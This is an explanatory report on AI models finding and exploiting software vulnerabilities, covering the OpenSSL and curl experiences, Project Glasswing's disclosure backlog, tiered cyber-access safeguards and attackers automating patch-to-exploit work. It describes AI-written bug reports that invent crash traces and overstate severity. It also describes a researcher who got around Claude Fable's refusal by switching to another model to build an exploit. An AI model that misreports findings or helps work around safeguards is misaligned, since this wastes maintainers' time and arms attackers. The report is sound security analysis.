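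In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of projects. That figure doesn't measure false alarms, which matter just as much to people reading the results. By March 2026, OpenAI had renamed the agent Codex Security and reported that false positives had fallen by more than half during the trial, but did not give the starting or final rate. Over 30 days, the agent scanned 1.2 million code changes and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems.

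### OpenSSL: twenty flaws in three releases

AISLE has the best-documented record from this period because OpenSSL publishes who found each flaw, who fixed it and how serious it was. AISLE began running its analyzer on OpenSSL in August 2025. It found three of the four flaws in the September release and all twelve in the January 2026 release. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a count in which AISLE found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 catalogue numbers.

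OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* rates one of the twelve January flaws as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low. Most of the ten could at worst crash a program, often only in unusual setups. But two of them show what reading code can add to fuzzing, which would probably miss both because neither has to cause a crash. When signing a large file with certain methods, one command-line tool ignored everything after the first 16 megabytes and still reported success. The other flaw, in a rarely used encryption function, could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted.

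People did much of the remaining work. AISLE is credited with five of the twelve fixes, one of them jointly with an OpenSSL developer. Other developers wrote the other seven, including those for the two most serious flaws. AISLE says the maintainers' knowledge of the code was essential for confirming the findings and making the fixes robust. AISLE also reported six more bugs in unreleased OpenSSL code, and the maintainers fixed them before release.

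Five more flaws in April 2026 brought AISLE's total in OpenSSL to 20, according to *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* by Stanislav Fort, who works at AISLE. Fort says AISLE's system wrote the fixes for 10 of the 20, which OpenSSL's maintainers accepted with little or no change. The maintainers also now run the analyzer on proposed changes before accepting them.

Other teams were starting to find the same flaws. Anthropic reported one of the five April flaws 63 days after AISLE had. Researchers from Tencent and elsewhere independently reported two more. OpenAI also lists January's two most serious flaws among its own discoveries. OpenSSL credits both to AISLE, and one of them also to Metadust.

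Three of the five flaws had more than one finder, a rate far above the old estimate that 5.7% of flaws are rediscovered each year. The sample is tiny, and OpenSSL attracts more bug hunters than almost any other library, so the rate elsewhere is surely lower. Even so, the overlap weakens the case for keeping such flaws secret for the full 90 days.

### More than 500 flaws from one model

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had put the model in a virtual machine with the projects' code, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, and had given it no special instructions on how to use them.

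One of the published examples resembles Big Sleep's first find. After fuzzing produced no useful results in Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, the model searched the code's history. It found an old change that added a missing size check, looked for other calls to the same function, and identified one without the check. It then built a file that crashed the program at that call.

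Finding another bug, in CGIF, a small library for writing GIF images, required understanding the compression method. The library assumed that compressed data would never be larger than the original, which is usually true, but some images grow when compressed. The model worked out how to make such an image, and the compressed data overflowed the buffer. A fuzzer could have run every line of this code without generating the sequence of values that breaks the assumption.

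Anthropic concentrated on memory errors because they are relatively easy to confirm. They crash the program or cause a sanitizer to report a fault. The model then removed duplicates and ranked the remaining findings. For the first round, Anthropic's own researchers checked every flaw and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company had to bring in outside researchers to help. Its later model, Claude Mythos, added many more findings.

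### curl and the cost of a false report

AI bug hunting also produced false reports, including some sent to Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl. In December 2023 someone reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. Stenberg replied that the code checked the length before copying. He got polite, fluent answers that did not address this, and concluded that a language model was writing them. In May 2025 another report included what looked like a debugger's record of a crash, but it named a function that did not exist.

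curl had paid rewards for vulnerability reports since 2019. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In earlier years the share had been above 15%. Each report took up three or four of the seven people on the security team, for anything from half an hour to three hours.

The time needed for each real vulnerability is easy to estimate:

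hours per real flaw = hours per report ÷ share of reports that are real

If three or four people each spend an hour on a report, it takes about 3.5 person-hours. The team then spends about 23 person-hours for each real flaw if 15% of reports describe one, and 70 if only 5% do.

Stenberg first asked people to say whether they had used AI, and banned those who sent invented reports. In January 2026 he announced that the rewards would end on the last day of the month. By then the program had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. People could still report flaws, but he wanted to remove the incentive to send guesses. A report that takes a minute to generate and has a 1 in 100 chance of earning $500 is worth $5 on average to the sender, however long other people spend reading it.

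Other projects had the same trouble. The founder of one AI bug-hunting startup, quoted in Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, said that a lot of reports look "like gold" but turn out to be worthless. Maintainers told OpenAI that they had too many bad reports, not too few reports. The incentive to exaggerate also exists without language models. SQLite's developers complain about fuzzer users who exaggerate their results because they gain money or prestige from the number and severity of their catalogue entries.

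A flood of reports can leave a project less secure even when it contains more real flaws. Suppose a team has time to check 20 reports a month. At first it gets 20 and finds the 3 that are real. Then cheap tools bring another 80 reports a month, 2 of them real. If the team can't tell good reports from bad without checking them, it will now find only 1 real flaw a month on average.

| Invented case, one month | Reports received | Real flaws among them | Reports people check | Real flaws they find |
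|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cheap AI reports | 20 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| After | 100 | 5 | 20 | 1 on average |
| After, with a test that a machine runs first | 100 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The last row assumes that every real report includes a working test, and that 10 of the false ones include a test that triggers something harmless. A machine can reject the other 85 false reports without taking anyone's time. The sender now has to show that the flaw exists, which adds little work for an agent like Big Sleep, since it has to build a test anyway. An invented debugger record won't pass this filter, because the machine runs the test itself.

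Chrome's security team adopted a filter of this kind. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the browser had already received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. Triaging each one used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes or longer. Software now removes spam and duplicates, then tests reproducible bugs on the operating system and browser version they affect. Google estimates the new process saves hundreds of hours a month. A volunteer project would have to build or borrow such a system and run strangers' code safely.

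A knowledgeable person can also do the filtering. In the autumn of 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers ran several AI code analyzers on curl and sent Stenberg a long list of suspected defects. Most were small bugs rather than vulnerabilities, but they were real, and by October curl's developers had merged about 50 fixes. Stenberg publicly praised the findings while he was fighting the false reports.

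People still have to do some of the triage even when they have a working test, because a crash does not show how serious a flaw is. OpenSSL gave a low severity rating to the April flaw that both AISLE and Anthropic found, since an attacker could exploit it only under narrow conditions. But the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.1 out of 10.

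## Project Glasswing in 2026: findings far ahead of fixes

Anyone could buy access to Claude Opus 4.6, the model that found the 500 flaws reported in February 2026. By April Anthropic had a much stronger bug finder, Claude Mythos Preview, and chose not to sell it. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations that build or maintain widely used software access to the model so they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar tool.

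Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it could both find software flaws and write exploits for them. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the model does both better than all but the most skilled people. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It found another flaw in the video library FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, it combined several flaws into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

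A public release would have shortened *A*, the time until attackers have an exploit, for many flaws at once. Withholding the model gave the partners time to try to shorten *D*, the time until machines have protection. Anthropic expected this head start to be brief because other companies would soon train similar models.

The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

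### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The partners keep most of their findings private. But Anthropic has also run its models on more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes the running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The dashboard appears to be the largest public record of vulnerabilities found by AI and people's efforts to fix them.

On 2 November 2026 the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model has reported, before anyone has checked it. Anthropic passes candidates to six outside security firms, prioritizing those that look most serious. The firms try to reproduce each one, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By that date they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

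That rate may not hold for the remaining candidates, because the firms have reviewed only a sixth of the total and did not choose that sixth at random. They also count a flaw as confirmed even if someone already knew of it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because ordinary use never reaches the faulty code.

Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that reviewers had by then checked 1,752 candidate flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 9% were not real flaws, 28% were real but less severe, and 62% were confirmed as high or critical.

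The confirmation rate has since risen in a way that is hard to explain. By 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November they had reviewed 1,368 more, but the number confirmed had grown by 1,433. New reviews can't account for all of that increase, so either someone changed the verdict on older findings or Anthropic changed how it counts. Anthropic mentions neither in its notes on the dashboard.

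Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports. Of these, 1,862 had gone through the outside firms, and Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. That leaves about 4,100 confirmed findings that the firms had not yet passed on. Some repeat known flaws, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

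Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports and released fixes for 629.

### How the backlog grows

Anthropic first published these totals on 22 May, when it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures the next day. In the 164 days after 22 May, the number of known patches rose from 97 to 629, or about 3.2 a day.

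| | 22 May | 2 November | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Patches | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| Candidates with no report yet | 21,423 | 32,879 | +70 |
| Reports with no patch yet | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

If the models had stopped finding candidates on 2 November, reporting the remaining ones at 21 a day would take more than four years. Patching the flaws already reported would take nearly four years at about three a day.

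These totals overstate the work required, since many candidates will turn out to be false, trivial or duplicate. Maintainers are also making some progress. They had patched 12% of reports by November, up from 6% in May, even though the number of unpatched reports tripled.

Finding flaws faster would help very little. If the models found 182 candidates a day instead of 91, maintainers would release no more patches, and the number of candidates waiting to be reported would grow by 161 a day instead of 70. The main benefit would be a wider choice of serious flaws to report first.

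A flaw in the backlog is no easier to attack than before the model found it, unless someone steals the details or finds the flaw independently. So for now the backlog is mostly a missed opportunity, but it becomes more dangerous as attackers get models that can find the same flaws.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches:

- Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers by custom have 90 days.
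- Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches with Claude and probably misses some.
- Maintainers had too much work already, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The later figures suggest that the gap between findings and fixes was not mainly due to reports being too recent to have patches. By 26 August, at least 90 days had passed since Anthropic sent the first 1,596 reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) says the dashboard showed 421 patches around then. Even if all 421 were for those early reports, nearly three-quarters would still have had no known patch. Some may not have needed one, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 unreviewed reports by May.

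curl's lead developer described the maintainer's side in an October talk. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that the invented reports of 2025 have largely given way to accurate ones, which arrive in large numbers. Someone still has to understand each report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. That takes hours to days, and the better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

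That fits Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a high-severity or critical flaw. The average includes only patched flaws, so it leaves out reports still waiting for attention.

### Companies that repair their own code

Organizations that scanned their own software fixed flaws much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Those fixes equal more than 40% of the patches that Anthropic's reports had led to across all open-source projects by November.

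Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which is worse at finding bugs than Mythos Preview, so a better model can't explain why they patched faster than the open-source projects.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Anthropic does not report how many of the 2,000 bugs Cloudflare has fixed.

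Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. When a company scans its own code, the finding goes straight to people who know what the program is for and which of its inputs an attacker could control. Their employer can tell them to stop other work and fix the flaw. Nobody has to write a report that convinces a stranger, or wait for an outside firm to check it. Facebook had the same advantages when it tested SapFix in 2018.

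Firefox is open source, but Mozilla pays engineers to work on it. Paid staff with authority over the code therefore seem to matter more than whether the code is public.

The rates of 100 and 3 a day do not fairly measure how hard each group works. Anthropic did not say how many companies used Claude Security or how severe their flaws were. Also, a company that starts a scan has already decided to spend time on the results, whereas most maintainers did not ask for theirs.

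### 217 fixes or 629?

The most detailed criticism comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". He links 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and knows of attacks on only two of them.

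Garrity's figure of 217 comes from a public ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside the dashboard. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks them down: 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two records and treats the 217 as part of the 629. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) does not define "fixed". However, Anthropic names an affected project only when the secrecy period ends, and in September Garrity could match the 202 ledger entries then marked as fixed to 113 named projects. The 217 are therefore probably the fixed flaws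 whose details are already public, while the 629 also include those whose details are still private.

The trend depends heavily on which count is used. Garrity reports that Anthropic added only 15 fixes in two months, based on the ledger's count, which rose from 202 to 217. Over the same period, the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Repairs continued at about three a day, but seven out of eight reports still had no known patch. Garrity's main complaint, that discovery is far ahead of repair, holds with either count.

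He also treats the 1,654 duplicates as evidence that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic held them back, but Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of its own findings. It withdraws an entry if others already knew about the flaw. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for Garrity's claim.

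The duplicates took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic noticed many of them only after sending the reports. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. In November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, it counted 3,225. The 1,654 duplicates would account for nearly all of the difference. If so, about a third of the unreviewed reports described a flaw that another Anthropic report already covered.

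### What counts as a real vulnerability

curl's developers have rejected most of the reports they have assessed. In the spring Stenberg received five findings from Mythos Preview that were labeled as confirmed. After hours of checking, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. By November he had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck gives the results for the 34 that curl had published: 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were vulnerabilities of low severity, and 9 still awaited a decision.

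This is consistent with a confirmation rate of 94.2% because the two groups are judging different things. An outside firm checks whether the bug is real. A maintainer also considers whether an attacker could gain anything from it, given how people are supposed to use the program. If a library crashes only when a programmer passes it invalid arguments, the firm may confirm the bug, but the maintainer may decide it isn't a vulnerability. The November batch also came from unreviewed model output, and curl has had more scrutiny than most projects, so its remaining serious flaws may be unusually rare.

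Severity ratings differ in the same direction. Among the entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. An inflated rating does harm even when the flaw is real, because maintainers use severity to decide what to read first.

On 26 October the curl project began requiring people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, as ordinary bugs. The developers blamed an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. The change saves them the work of handling minor flaws in secret, but attackers can now read about those flaws as soon as the developers do.

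### Claims that outsiders can't check

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, suspected that something was wrong with the data, and criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also rejected the popular belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

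Anthropic's general answer is that publishing details before users have a fix would help attackers. As a partial substitute, it publishes a hash of each finding in the ledger. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one character of the document changes the code completely. When Anthropic later releases the details of a finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the one published earlier.

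This prevents Anthropic from inventing or rewriting a finding afterward, but until the details come out, readers have only the company's word that the finding is real or serious. By November, far more details were public than when Schneier wrote, including those of flaws in OpenSSL, PostgreSQL, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic about VulnCheck's criticism but had received no reply by the time it published Poireault's article.

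The largest claim about Glasswing is also the hardest to check. In October Anthropic announced that the project had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the number comes from a survey of only some of the partners. Anthropic's own open-source scanning found another 5,500 verified flaws between April and October. Anthropic or its partners had rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as high or critical severity.

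The open-source flaws are about 4% of that total and the only part with a public ledger. For the rest, readers don't know which companies answered, what each one counted as verified, or whether two companies counted the same flaw in a shared component. The announcement also doesn't include the number of fixes. The total could easily be too low, since some partners are missing and the survey stops in July.

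Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, or more than 600,000 flaws. The partners missing from the survey and the months after July would then have to account for at least four times as many flaws as the survey found. The partners with the most to report may well have been the most likely to answer. If so, scaling up from their answers would give too high a number.

### Sending unreviewed findings to volunteers

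Anthropic's first remedy was OSS Scanner, a free service launched on 8 October. It scans a project with the company's strongest models and emails the results to the maintainers without the human review that was slowing Anthropic's reports. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and that people had reviewed only about 6,000.

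Maintainers have to apply, and Anthropic chooses projects by much the same criteria as Google's OSS-Fuzz, such as how many people depend on the software. According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), each report explains the suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, when a fix is available, how to repair it. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, which might prevent some of the misjudgments that curl encountered. They can also pause the reports. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline, but one may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw.

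Anthropic had professional security testers check 97 findings, from 48 projects, that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or found, and 1 was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, quoted by Pogorelec, considers Anthropic's raw reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He said a working exploit helps most because it lets an engineer verify the flaw right away.

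OpenSSL has a corporation behind it, while curl has a security team of seven, which suggests that their experiences have differed so much partly because OpenSSL can spend more on triage. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so the service can help least where backlogs are largest.

### Sending fixes instead of reports

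Another remedy is to do more of the work before reporting a flaw to its maintainer. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that confirms each finding and attaches a reproducible proof before reporting it. The service has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. He attributes the higher rate to the checking. His service averaged 8 findings per project and Anthropic about 7.5, so a lighter load on each maintainer probably doesn't explain the difference. But the figures are his own, and he may have picked smaller or more responsive projects.

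Models can also write the patch. For each confirmed finding, Anthropic's *Claude Security* prepares a fix on a separate copy of the code, and an engineer can inspect the fix before accepting it. OpenAI's Codex Security and Google's CodeMender also write patches. Open-source projects accepted 72 CodeMender patches in six months, all of which Google's researchers had checked first. That is about one every two and a half days, compared with Glasswing's three a day.

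A proposed patch does not settle whether the flaw is real and serious, and in Stenberg's experience deciding that takes most of the maintainer's time. The maintainer must also check the patch, since in Team Atlanta's tests about a fifth of even the best agent's patches were wrong. A patch probably saves the most time when it comes with a working exploit, which the maintainer can run before and after applying the fix.

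### Credits and cash

Money could in principle buy more of maintainers' time. When Glasswing began, Anthropic donated $4 million in cash. The Apache Software Foundation got $1.5 million, and the other $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to the open-source security efforts OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which it pays out in Claude usage credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

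According to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), the fund supports patching known flaws in widely used projects, building automatic scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. TNW objects that "credits are not maintainers." The credits are useful only if a project has people to run the model and judge its output.

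Cash makes up about 3% of what Anthropic has committed, counting the $100 million in credits from April. Clearing the backlog might take about 20 years of one engineer's work and cost about $4 million. This rough estimate assumes that each of the 4,458 reports without a patch takes one full working day to assess and fix, and that an engineer works 220 days a year and costs $200,000 a year. At three days per report, the cost would be about $12 million.

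Either sum is small compared with the credits, so the cost of labor alone does not explain the backlog. The work is spread over 680 projects, and in each only a few people know the code well enough to judge a report. A newly hired engineer would need time to learn a project and earn its maintainers' trust. Cash, unlike credits, could still pay volunteers who already know the code to spend more time on this work.

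### Who may use the strongest models

Anthropic gradually widened access after April. In August it let Claude Security customers run scans with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, and began building the model into other companies' security products. Users of those products get results, such as alerts or suggested patches, but cannot prompt the model to write an exploit.

On 6 October Anthropic opened direct access to vetted defenders in three tiers, under rules set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The last column shows how many of 50 simulated attack tasks the safeguards blocked when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, as The Hacker News reports.

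| Access | Who can apply | Main uses | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws | 50 of 50 |
| Defense | Organizations and individuals, including maintainers | Responding to attacks, checking whether flaws are real | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | 0 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | No figure |

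With Red Team access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. An attacker who obtained Defense access by fraud would therefore get little help with this kind of attack, but one who obtained Red Team access would have the model's full ability. Anthropic relies on vetting to prevent such fraud. Applicants must give evidence such as a security certification or a record of published work, and the company reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government.

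OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. Escape, a security company in both programs, says they share a problem because a defender who asks a model to prove that a flaw is exploitable is making the same request as an attacker. Google has mostly limited its agents, Big Sleep and CodeMender, to its own researchers, who send the results to the affected projects.

In April, Anthropic reserved an earlier model for about 50 organizations. By November, a volunteer maintainer who passed an identity check could use a newer one, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense access within two days.

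## How fast attackers moved in 2026

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a few months' lead over attackers. During those months attackers got faster too, mostly at exploiting flaws that developers had already patched. The evidence that they also found more zero-days is much weaker.

### What a patch gives away

Anyone who compares a program before and after a patch can see where the fault was and often guess what triggers it. If a patched image viewer now refuses captions longer than 256 characters, a longer caption probably triggers the fault in the old version.

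David Brumley, whose company later built Mayhem, helped automate this comparison. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, gave their software the old and new versions of five Microsoft programs. It produced an exploit for each, usually within minutes, though some exploits only crashed the program. The researchers also pointed out that Windows Update delivers a patch to different computers at different times, so whoever gets it early can use it to attack the computers still waiting.

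Their method did not work on every patch. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* explains that attackers usually still needed a specialist and a lot of time, and that this delay protected people who were slow to update.

At Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested how much of the delay remains, using Claude Mythos Preview and several weaker models (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). They chose flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about them. The table combines results from Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

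| Mythos Preview | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Main material | Source code of the patch | Compiled files and public descriptions |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| First result | An exploit within an hour | A crash in 31 minutes |

The Firefox exploit was ready about 18 days before the release that contained the fix, so even a user who updated on release day would have been exposed for that long. Firefox's developers work in the open, so outsiders can read a patch before users can install it. But browsers confine web pages to a sandbox, so an attacker would normally need a second flaw to take over the whole computer.

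Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The model crashed the system with 18 of the 21 flaws and used 8 of them to gain privileges that an ordinary user should not have. Axios reports that the longest of those eight exploits took about 5.7 hours, while SecurityWeek reports that the model delivered all eight within 18 hours. The first figure may be for the slowest exploit alone and the second for the whole batch. Both are well under the seven days that Anthropic estimates a Windows patch typically takes to reach 90% of an organization's managed devices.

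Keeping Mythos Preview off the market only partly protected against this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each crashed Windows with 13 of the flaws, and Opus 4.8 with 15. An attacker who can crash a machine still has much work to do to control it, but the crash confirms where the flaw is and how to reach it.

The researchers conclude, in a passage quoted by gentic.news, that one person without special expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Not every patch would yield an exploit, since even Mythos Preview failed on 23 of the 39 flaws, but an attacker can use whichever exploits work.

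### Automated attacks on patched flaws

By November Google had found an attacker using language models in this way with no human in the loop. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, summarizes Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The group's analysts found the attacker's software on a server left open to the internet. The software used several language models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it. Only two months earlier, the group had said it knew of no fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

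The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Because the server also held tools for older methods, such as guessing passwords, the stolen data don't show how many victims the operator reached through patches.

Google's analysts think using models on patched flaws may be more efficient for attackers than hunting for zero-days. A patch gives a model a limited amount of material to study, and the attacker knows it contains a flaw. A search for a zero-day may cover an entire program and find nothing.

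Attackers used both zero-day and n-day exploits against PaperCut's software for managing office printers. In late August 2026, they were already exploiting two unknown flaws in its print servers, before defenders could patch them. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organizations. The security company GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to write their exploits. In one case, they went from a first foothold to control of the organization's network within minutes.

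An organization that updated its print server within three days would have avoided the later campaign, but not necessarily the original attacks.

Other attacks in 2026 began sooner after disclosure. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it became public, and one in Marimo, a programming notebook, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. A skilled person can work that fast without AI, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the attackers used it.

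Agents can also speed up the rest of an attack. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes how attackers used agents to break into a cloud service, then plan, build and run a large-scale campaign to steal passwords and other credentials, all in less than six hours.

Attackers have adapted open-source agents that security testers use. One attacker used such an agent during a break-in at an American aerospace organization, and another scanned a wide range of organizations in Asia from late August to early October. According to Riley, agents that run without restrictions are unusually noisy, which makes them easier to detect for now. Defenders can't count on that for long, because attackers can make the agents quieter by slowing them down somewhat.

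### Secret fixing periods under strain

Coordinated disclosure works only if outsiders don't learn enough about a flaw to go looking for it. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, said that outsiders now need very little information to do so.

Willison (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that OCaml developers had shared a patch for discussion, which normally takes a few days, with a release in a week or two. Within about ten minutes of the patch being shared, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for the kind of flaw the patch fixed. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code repositories.

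The probes are weak evidence by themselves, because web servers constantly receive automated probes for common flaws and these could have been a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own test is more convincing. His agents found the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company.

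Even if a maintainer publishes no code, a question to a colleague or a notice that an urgent release is coming may narrow an attacker's search for a flaw to one part of a program. In the past, an outsider with such a hint still had to read a lot of code. An agent can now do that reading for a small fee, so attackers can afford to follow up many hints that lead nowhere.

Even without hints, a long secret period becomes riskier as rediscovery becomes more common. By the older estimate, others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which implies a chance of about 1.4% over 90 days. Suppose better models raised the yearly rate to 50%. The chance over 90 days would then be about 16%, and a 30-day period would cut it to about 5.5%. (Some of the people who rediscover a flaw will be defenders, so the risk of attack is lower than these figures.)

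Maintainers often need much of the time they get to fix a flaw. A timeline on the oss-sec mailing list covers an OCaml flaw discovered on 4 November 2025. The finder emailed the leading maintainers the next day, got no response, and tried other channels. Developers had a first patch on 16 December, but fuzzing exposed further problems a day later. They finished a better patch on 24 December, and maintainers reviewed it on 2 January, 59 days after the discovery. Rushing out the first patch would have pointed attackers to a flaw that was only partly fixed.

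The growing number of security reports makes shorter deadlines harder to meet. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. He used AI to sort them and draft fixes, but they still took up a huge amount of his time.

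OCaml's security team decides case by case whether to keep a report secret, considering how severe the flaw is, how many people use the affected software and whether the flaw affects other projects. Madhavapeddy has proposed developing fixes in private and releasing software continuously, so that users can get a fix as soon as outsiders can read it. Private development means fewer people can review a patch before release. Continuous releases help only users who install them, and give those users more updates to deal with.

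Secret periods still make sense for flaws that are hard to find and known to few people. The weakest part of the custom is the gap between publishing a patch and releasing the corrected software. During that gap, attackers gain information while users get no protection, and a project can eliminate it without leaving developers less time to write the patch.

### Counting the days to exploitation

Laboratory tests and individual attacks show how fast attackers can move, and two security companies publish figures on their typical speed. Mandiant, which Google owns, counts the days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw, so the number is negative if attackers exploited the flaw before the patch. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects Mandiant's figures since 2018.

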